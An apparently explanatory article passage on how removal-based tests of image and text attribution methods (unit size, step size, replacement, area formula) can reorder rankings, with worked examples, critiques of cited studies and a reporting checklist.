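| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The search was less successful on the other datasets. On MNIST, it moved LRP from last place to first but couldn't put KernelSHAP first. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency stayed first in every chosen setting, though on ImageNet the setting chosen for KernelSHAP reduced Saliency's lead over it from 3.79 to 0.45.

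### Separating the replacement from the step size

Wickstrøm and colleagues don't report how much each setting contributed to these changes. The partial answer below is an inference from their published scores.

The reported areas appear to be sums over the steps rather than averages. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps. If the recorded output is a probability, the sum over 28 steps can't exceed 28. But KernelSHAP scored 50.77 in the setting chosen to favour LRP on MNIST. That setting must therefore have used the smallest step size, 14 pixels, which takes 56 steps and roughly doubles every sum.

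Wickstrøm and colleagues also published MNIST scores for a test in which they changed only the replacement, from uniform noise to blur. This makes it possible to compare the effect of blur alone with the effect of the whole chosen setting:

| MNIST setting | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, 28 pixels per step | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Blur, 28 pixels per step | 19.31 | 22.96 | 24.87 |
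| Chosen to favour LRP | 37.79 | 46.23 | 50.77 |
| Chosen to favour LRP, scores halved | 18.90 | 23.12 | 25.39 |

The last row is close to the row for blur alone. Blur therefore seems to have reversed the order, moving LRP from last to first, while the smaller steps mainly enlarged the gaps. LRP leads Saliency by 3.65 with blur alone and by 8.44 in the chosen setting, but halving the scores reduces the latter to 4.22.

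In other searches, the step size seems to have been the only setting that affected the scores. With the trapezoid rule, 28 measurements have 27 intervals between them, 56 measurements have 55, and 14 measurements have 13. If the curve itself stays the same, smaller steps should multiply each summed area by 55/27, or 2.04, and larger steps by 13/27, or 0.48. Five of the twelve searches produced almost exactly these factors:

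| Collection and favoured method | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Saliency | 2.04 | 2.05 | 2.06 |
| MNIST, KernelSHAP | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| FashionMNIST, Saliency | 2.04 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| FashionMNIST, KernelSHAP | 2.04 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| PneumoniaMNIST, LRP | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.05 |

The order of the three methods didn't change in any of these five cases. (For KernelSHAP on FashionMNIST, the paper gives a starting score of 18.28 in one table and 21.45 in three others. Only 18.28 fits the expected factor, so the other value is probably a mistake.)

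In most of these comparisons, smaller steps were unlikely to change the order. For two curves that fall from 1 to 0, using 27 equal intervals can distort the gap between them by at most 0.037. Dividing the starting scores by 27 puts them on the same scale, and five of the six gaps between neighbouring methods then exceed this limit. The results therefore provide little evidence about methods with closer scores.

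Summed areas also explain why the searches picked certain step sizes. Smaller steps double the lead of a method that is ahead, and larger steps halve the deficit of one that is behind. In the search that favoured KernelSHAP on MNIST, KernelSHAP trailed Saliency by 1.81 instead of 3.71 because the test added up half as many scores. Dividing by the number of intervals would have removed almost all of this apparent improvement.

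The same applies to a second kind of search, in which Wickstrøm and colleagues tried to minimise each method's score separately. LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86. Larger steps alone lowered it to 12.07, which accounts for about three quarters of the improvement.

On PneumoniaMNIST, the replacement is the most likely reason LRP fell from first place to last. A change in step size can't explain the fall, because it should move all three methods' scores in the same direction, and LRP's score rose from 21.31 to about 26 while the other two fell. Normalisation should have no effect here, because the common ways of doing it, such as subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, keep the pixels in the same order.

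On PneumoniaMNIST, the settings chosen for Saliency and those chosen for KernelSHAP gave nearly identical scores, and the two methods were only about 0.4 apart under each. If these settings differed only in normalisation, random differences in the noise could have caused the swap. The evidence that the settings could make either of these two methods win is therefore weaker than the evidence that they could decide whether LRP came first or last.

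### The Quantus tutorials

The Quantus toolkit includes tutorials that count how often each method takes each rank as the settings change. Like Schulz and colleagues' correlation test, the tutorials compare a map's total score for random sets of pixels with the drop in the model's output.

The tutorials combine three set sizes (2, 52 and 102 pixels), two replacements and two correlation formulas, which gives 12 settings. One tutorial uses 17 ImageNet pictures and the MobileNet V3 network. The Quantus tutorial for CIFAR-10 uses 200 pictures and a small network that is about 61% accurate. The table shows how often each method had the highest or lowest score across the 12 settings. Higher scores are better.

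| Method | ImageNet, highest | ImageNet, lowest | CIFAR-10, highest | CIFAR-10, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 5 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| GradientShap | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| FusionGrad | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Occlusion | – | – | 3 | 3 |

On ImageNet, every method took every rank at least once. The tutorial concludes that the ranking differs significantly between settings, but chance could produce a similar table. The test draws only ten random sets per picture. If a map's scores had nothing to do with the model's output, a correlation based on ten sets would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, and the average over 17 pictures would have one of about 0.08. The five scores printed in the tutorial range from −0.06 to 0.12, so they are hard to distinguish from zero.

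On CIFAR-10, the corresponding standard deviation is only about 0.02 because there are more pictures. Saliency scored lowest in 8 of the 12 settings, which would rarely happen by chance if all four methods were equally good. Some of the differences between methods are therefore probably real.

Neither tutorial shows an effect of granularity, since both pool the ranks over all 12 settings. The test also has no removal curve, so the set size isn't a step size. Even the largest set covers only 0.2% of an ImageNet image. Studying the set size would require comparing the three sizes separately for each replacement and formula, with many more random sets.

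### Changing only the replacement

The evidence that the replacement alone can reorder methods is stronger. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 with over 2,000 ImageNet pictures. They varied only the replacement, using 11 that included noise, constant colours, local averages, shuffled pixels, and fillers that keep part of the picture's frequency content. The deletion ranking changed considerably from one replacement to another, and they found the same problem with a vision transformer.

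They also show why this can happen even in a simple linear model. Suppose the output is 8x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.9. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 0.8 for x₁ and 1.8 for x₂, so x₂ matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ matters more. The results differ because the effect of zeroing a feature depends on both its weight and its value, while the effect of adding noise depends only on its weight.

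Picard and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE give the best deletion order when features are replaced with zero. They conclude that Saliency and SmoothGrad are best when the tester adds noise. The second proof seems to have a sign error, because noise between 0 and 1 raises the output for features with positive weights, while a good deletion score requires the output to fall. Their main point still holds, because the best order depends on different quantities for the two replacements.

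Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings on ResNet50. Picard and colleagues don't take this as evidence that insertion is more reliable, because they found that about 80% of the insertion score came from altered pictures that were far from the training data in the model's internal representation. Insertion may therefore mainly give high scores to methods that quickly restore something the model can recognise.

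Blücher and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with LeRF rankings, which correspond to insertion, varying more than MoRF rankings (23 against 17). They also varied the number of superpixels and the model, and included diffusion inpainting among the replacements. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so it isn't clear that either removal order is generally more stable.

Picard and colleagues removed only pixels. Their result might be weaker for patches, since Stassin and colleagues found that the ranking of methods barely depended on the filler when they removed patches. But Stassin's group tested only four simple fillers, which didn't include blur or inpainting. A test could settle this by combining several units with a wide range of fillers and reporting the ranking for each combination.

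### Why some rankings stay the same

In other studies, the rankings hardly changed. Rieger and Hansen got similar IROF results with two segmentation algorithms, and the normalised AOPC of Edin and colleagues changed the order of language models much more than the order of attribution methods. These results are compatible with the reversals because the studies made different changes to the test. Two algorithms that produce segments of similar size may give almost the same test, while single pixels and patches of 196 pixels give very different tests. Methods with very different scores can also keep their order when methods with close scores swap.

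Møller and colleagues consider the theoretical case of a model whose best set of n features is always part of its best set of n + 1. One ranking of the features then gives the best possible insertion score at every point on the curve, so no choice of step size or stopping point can make another map score higher, as long as the unit and the replacement stay the same.

This condition fails when features work only in combination. Suppose a classifier gives a cow picture a score of 0.3 when only the grass is visible, which is higher than for any other single part. It gives 0.9 when the head and flank are both visible, and 0.4 or less for any other pair. A map that ranks the grass first does best after one step, while one that ranks the head and flank first does best after two. The better-scoring map can therefore depend on the step at which the tester measures.

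The step size could also affect the ranking for very large images. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) uses deletion steps of 1% for ordinary images but logarithmically spaced steps for very large ones. The relevant evidence in a very large image may cover less than 0.01% of it, and if the steps are evenly spaced, the first may remove all of that evidence.

Suppose the evidence in an image of a billion pixels covers 100,000 pixels. Map A ranks these pixels first, while map B ranks 5 million irrelevant pixels above them. With steps of 1%, the first step removes 10 million pixels, so the evidence is gone by the first measurement with either map. The test can't detect A's advantage, and small differences later in the curve could put B ahead. Measurements at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% would show that A's curve falls much earlier than B's.

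Because the steps are uneven, their weighting also matters. The difference between the two maps adds only about 0.005 to the area if the tester weights each step by its width, but it counts for much more if every step has the same weight. Changing the spacing could therefore reverse a ranking by revealing a difference that larger steps miss or by giving the start of the curve more weight.

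## Checking that a ranking holds and reporting the settings

A single ranking of attribution methods doesn't show whether the order would change with another unit or step size. To find out, a tester can repeat the test with a few other settings and compare the rankings. The tester can reuse the same saliency maps and many of the model runs across settings.

### A checking procedure

1. Fix the settings before seeing any results. Choose a main setting that fits the purpose of the maps, and list the alternatives. A tester who chooses afterwards may do by accident what Wickstrøm and colleagues did on purpose, which was to find settings that favour one method.
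2. Choose a small grid of units and step sizes. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the units could be single pixels, squares of 8 by 8 pixels and squares of 16 by 16. Removing 1/98 of the picture per step then means removing 512 pixels, 8 small squares or 2 large ones, so the share per step is the same for every unit.
3. Compute each saliency map once and use it in every test. Keep the images, replacement, removal order, recorded output and area formula the same too.
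4. Add a random baseline for each unit, because scattered pixels and solid squares damage a picture differently. Average several random orders per image.
5. Save the model's score for every image at every step.
6. Rank the methods in each setting and compare the rankings.

Larger step sizes need no extra model runs, because a curve with 98 steps contains every point of the curves with 49, 14 and 7 steps. With four methods, one random order, three units, both removal orders and 500 pictures, the whole grid takes about 1.5 million model runs.

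If one method does no better than random removal, its maps may be poor. If most methods do worse than random removal, the setting itself is suspect, probably because the model can't recognise the altered pictures. The tester should still report that setting. Unless the plan already included a rule for dropping settings, dropping one after seeing the results would again let the tester choose settings based on their results, which the first step prevented.

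### Comparing rankings with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of methods agrees if the same method is ahead in both rankings. Then

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

Suppose four methods rank J, K, L, M with single pixels and J, L, K, M with squares. Four methods form six pairs:

| Pair | Ahead with pixels | Ahead with squares | Agrees? |
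|---|---|---|---|
| J and K | J | J | yes |
| J and L | J | J | yes |
| J and M | J | J | yes |
| K and L | K | L | no |
| K and M | K | K | yes |
| L and M | L | L | yes |

Five pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

Swapping J and K at the top would also give 0.67 but would change the winner, so the tester should report separately whether first place changed. With only four methods, 0.67 is also weak evidence of agreement, because 4 of the 24 possible orders agree at least that closely with any given ranking.

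This calculation should exclude the random baseline. If the baseline came last in both tests, it would add four agreeing pairs and raise tau to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80, even though the tests would agree no better on the order of the four real methods.

### Separating the effect of settings from noise

Two methods with similar scores may swap places only because the tester used a limited number of images. Resampling shows how likely this is. From 500 tested images, the tester draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then recomputes the average areas and repeats the process about 1,000 times. Each draw must use the same images for every method and setting, because some images are harder than others for all of them. Resampling uses the saved scores, so the model doesn't have to run again.

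Suppose method J scores higher than method K with single pixels and slightly lower with squares. The intervals below extend about two standard errors on each side.

| | Lead of J over K | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.020 |
| Squares | −0.003 | 0.005 | −0.013 to 0.007 |
| Change in the lead | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.025 |

The interval for the change excludes zero, so the unit affected the gap between the methods. But the interval for the gap with squares includes zero, so these results don't show that K is better with squares. The tester can report that J leads with pixels and that the two are about level with squares, but not that the ranking reversed.

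Noise also lowers tau. To measure by how much, the tester can split the images into two halves and compute tau between the pixel rankings on the two halves, then between the pixel ranking on the first half and the square ranking on the second. If both values are around 0.7 over many random splits, switching from pixels to squares has had no visible effect, whereas values of 0.9 and 0.3 would show that the switch changed the ranking.

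The toolkit attribench includes plots for two related statistics, the Wilcoxon test for paired results and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement.

Resampling images doesn't capture the noise from random fillers or from attribution methods that use random samples, so these need repeated runs with different seeds. Resampling also doesn't remove the error from coarse steps.

### Symmetric relevance gain

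If the rankings still differ, the tester may want to combine them. Blücher and colleagues propose the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which is the LeRF area minus the MoRF area. They derive it from a map's improvement over random removal in each order. If R is the area under the random baseline, then

SRG = (LeRF area − R) + (R − MoRF area) = LeRF area − MoRF area.

The baseline cancels because a high R makes it easier to improve on random removal in the MoRF order and harder in the LeRF order by the same amount. In the cow example, the LeRF area is 0.68 and the MoRF area is 0.32. If R is 0.50, the two gains are 0.18 and 0.18. If R is 0.60, they are 0.08 and 0.28. The sum is 0.36 both times. (The first formula in the paper labels a high MoRF area and a low LeRF area as better, which is the wrong way round. The later formulas are correct.)

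Over Blücher and colleagues' 40 settings, SRG produced 7 different rankings, compared with 17 for MoRF and 23 for LeRF. The remaining disagreements under SRG involved neighbouring methods near the bottom of the ranking. LRP's score also varied much less under SRG, with a standard deviation across the settings of about 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the MoRF gain and 0.11 for the LeRF gain.

A likely reason for this is that SRG gives more weight to whichever removal order separates the methods better, which is LeRF when R is low and MoRF when R is high. The cancellation alone can't explain it, because R is the same for every method within one setting, so subtracting it never changes their ranking.

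Samek and colleagues had already defined the measure, the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, in an appendix, as Blücher and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Samek and colleagues used it to choose a replacement. With LRP maps on one photograph collection, random colours gave a much larger area than blur or a constant colour. This strong dependence on the replacement fits poorly with Blücher and colleagues' claim that SRG is independent of it. Samek and colleagues recorded raw scores instead of probabilities, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, SRG values from tests with different replacements are not safe to compare.

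SRG also doesn't correct for the way pixel scores combine inside larger units. The four-pixel example, in which method A did better with single pixels and method B with patches, gives these values:

| | SRG, single pixels | SRG, two patches |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| Method B | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The ranking reverses, as it did with the MoRF area alone. The best possible score also falls from 0.24 to 0.07 with the larger units. Blücher and colleagues give the best possible SRG as one, but a map can approach that only if the whole output depends on a tiny part of the picture. A lower SRG with larger units therefore doesn't mean that the map got worse.

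### Mean resilience rank

Wickstrøm and colleagues average ranks instead of scores. In each setting, the method with the lowest area gets rank 0, the next gets 1, and so on. Their mean resilience rank is the average of a method's ranks over all settings, divided by the number of methods, and lower is better. With three methods, the possible values in a single setting are 0, 0.33 and 0.67. Ranking avoids the problem that summed areas depend on the number of steps.

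Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that LRP and KernelSHAP rank consistently higher than Saliency, with mean ranks of 0.29, 0.31 and 0.41 respectively over their four image collections. But these values are hard to reconcile with the scores in the same paper. On FashionMNIST, LRP's rank is 0.33 with a standard deviation of zero, which would mean it came second in every setting, yet it has the worst score of the three in the starting setting. On ImageNet, Saliency has the worst mean rank, although it came first in the starting setting and in all three settings that the search selected.

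The result also depends on which methods take part. Suppose A beats B in two settings out of three:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, compared only with B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| B, compared only with A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| A, with C and D included | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |
| B, with C and D included | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

Methods C and D rank below both A and B in the first two settings and between A and B in the third. Including them puts B ahead of A, even though the scores of A and B haven't changed. Someone could therefore improve a method's position by adding suitable competitors.

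The choice of settings matters in a similar way. In Wickstrøm and colleagues' 18 settings, step size and normalisation probably changed the order only rarely, so the average mostly reflects the three replacements. Two of these are noise, so noise gets about two thirds of the weight, which favours methods that do well with it. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen set of settings could make manipulation worse, and recommend publishing the ranking for each dataset as well as the average.

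Ranks also hide the size of the gaps, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.2.

### Meta-Rank

Averaging can also cover different models and datasets. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li et al., 2024) compared eight attribution methods on 13 combinations of a convolutional network and an image dataset, using both removal orders, for a total of 26 test cases. The datasets included satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet photographs.

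They first used Spearman's correlation, which is also 1 for identical rankings, to measure how well the rankings agreed. They called a correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changed | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Image collection | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

The ranking was much more stable during the training of a single network. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the rankings after 100 and 150 rounds of training each differed from the final ranking in only one respect. A ranking may therefore hold for later versions of the same network but not for a different network. Gevaert and colleagues also found that results on one dataset don't necessarily carry over to others.

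In four of the test cases, Duan and colleagues filled removed pixels with a weighted average of their neighbours, as Rong and colleagues recommend. They still found no strong correlations among the four cases.

Their combined score, Meta-Rank, starts with how often each method beats each of the others. If method p beats method q in a share P of the cases, their scores κ should satisfy

κ_p − κ_q = log( P / (1 − P) ).

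Winning 13 of 26 cases gives a difference of 0, and winning 20 gives log(20/6), or about 1.2. Eight methods form 28 pairs, giving 28 such equations for eight scores, and generally no set of scores satisfies them all exactly. If one method won all 26 cases against another, the difference would be infinite, so software has to limit it.

| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 2.32 |
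| Integrated gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLift | 1.08 |
| Saliency | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

The scores add up to zero, so a positive score only means that a method did better than the average of these eight.

This order is very different from the results with larger units. Input-times-gradient came last in Blücher and colleagues' comparison with 25 superpixels, and Guided Grad-CAM came far ahead of integrated gradients in Schulz and colleagues' tile tests. The networks, replacements and versions of the methods also differed, so the unit may not be the only reason. All 26 of Duan and colleagues' cases removed pixels, and they expect a wider range of test cases to reduce the bias this causes. That works only if the bias favours different methods in different cases. More networks and datasets can't average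 out an advantage that speckled or smooth maps have in every pixel test.

### When the question fixes the unit

Averaging over units makes sense only if the tester has no reason to prefer one of them. Suppose a radiologist wants to know which of several lesions led a model to its diagnosis. The right unit is then the lesion, and a test with single pixels answers a different question. Averaging the two can select the wrong method:

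| | Rank with pixels | Rank with squares | Rank with lesions | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method N | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Method P | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Method Q | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |

Method N has the best average but is the worst choice for the radiologist. Testing by lesion requires lesion outlines, which SLIC can't be relied on to produce.

The same applies to text. A lawyer who wants to know which sentence of a contract an answer came from needs a test that removes sentences, while someone who wants to know which word made a filter block a message needs one that removes words.

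The user's question can also determine the removal order. If a user needs to know whether the highlighted parts are enough to sustain the prediction, the LeRF area measures this directly, while SRG also reflects whether the model needed those parts. Step size is different, because no user's question depends on how often the tester ran the model. Averaging in results from larger steps only adds error, so the tester should use the smallest practical step size. Averaging over replacements is easier to justify, since users rarely have a reason to prefer grey over blur.

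### Default settings in software

Many testers rely on a toolkit's default settings. Quantus and attribench both offer a test that removes pixels and a version of IROF, which removes segments.

| | Quantus, pixel flipping | attribench, deletion | Quantus, IROF | attribench, IROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | one feature per step | 100 steps | one segment after another | 100 steps |
| Segmentation | – | – | SLIC | SLIC |
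| Replacement | black | the tester chooses | mean | the tester chooses |
| Recorded output | probability | raw score | probability | raw score |
| Result | full curve, area on request | area under or over the curve | area over the curve, averaged over images | area under or over the curve |

For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the pixel test takes 50,176 model runs with the Quantus default and about 100 with the attribench default. A third toolkit, Xplique, uses 10 steps, which can cause an error of up to 0.05 in the area for a curve that falls steadily from 1 to 0. The areas from Quantus and attribench aren't on the same scale, because one uses probabilities and the other uses raw scores.

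In Quantus, switching from the default pixel test to the default IROF test also changes the replacement from black to a mean value. Comparing the two therefore doesn't isolate the effect of using segments instead of pixels.

Like Quantus, attribench has no setting for the number of segments in IROF. Its default of 100 steps can exceed the number of segments. A picture with 80 segments has only 81 stages of removal, so some of the 100 measurements must repeat the same altered picture.

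The text library from for-sight-ai avoids a hidden choice of unit by requiring the tester to specify tokens, words, sentences or another unit. It does have a default number of steps, 100, which is more than the number of words in a short review.

### What a paper should state

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions whose scores add up to a prediction or a difference between predictions. They treat the unit as part of the problem definition, and warn that scores for pixels, superpixels, tokens and words aren't directly comparable unless the paper explains how it grouped them. They also ask papers to report the model output, the replacement or reference input, the random seeds and the uncertainty.

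The checklist is a proposal, and it covers the attribution method in more detail than the removal test. One of its worked examples reports an insertion area of 0.74 for an image classifier without a step size, stopping point or area formula. A paper that reports a removal test should therefore add to it. The full set of details is:

- the model, the images or texts and their number, and whether the test records probabilities, raw scores or accuracy;
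- the unit and its size, and for segments also the algorithm, its settings and the average number of segments obtained;
- how the tester combined scores within a unit, whether the scores kept their signs, and how the tester enlarged coarse maps;
- the removal order, and whether the test deletes or inserts;
- the replacement, and the number of repeats if it is random;
- the step size, both in units and as a share of the input, with the rounding rule for short texts;
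- the stopping point;
- the area formula, including whether it counts the starting score, whether the axis measures units or share of the input, and any adjustment for the first and last scores;
- the area under the random baseline for the same unit;
- the uncertainty across images and across random seeds;
- every other setting the tester tried, with its ranking and its tau against the main setting;
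- the software version, with any defaults the tester kept.

Most of this fits into a few lines. An entry for the grid described above might read: "500 ImageNet pictures, ResNet-50, probability of the predicted class; 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, mean of signed scores; MoRF and LeRF deletion with the dataset's mean colour; two squares per step until the picture is empty; trapezoid rule, axis from 0 to 1, no adjustment." The random baseline, the intervals and the rankings from the other settings can go in a table.

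Publishing the saved scores for each image is more useful than publishing the areas. Other researchers can then apply a different area formula, try larger steps or an earlier stopping point, and resample the images without access to the model. They would need new model runs only to change the unit, the replacement or the removal order.
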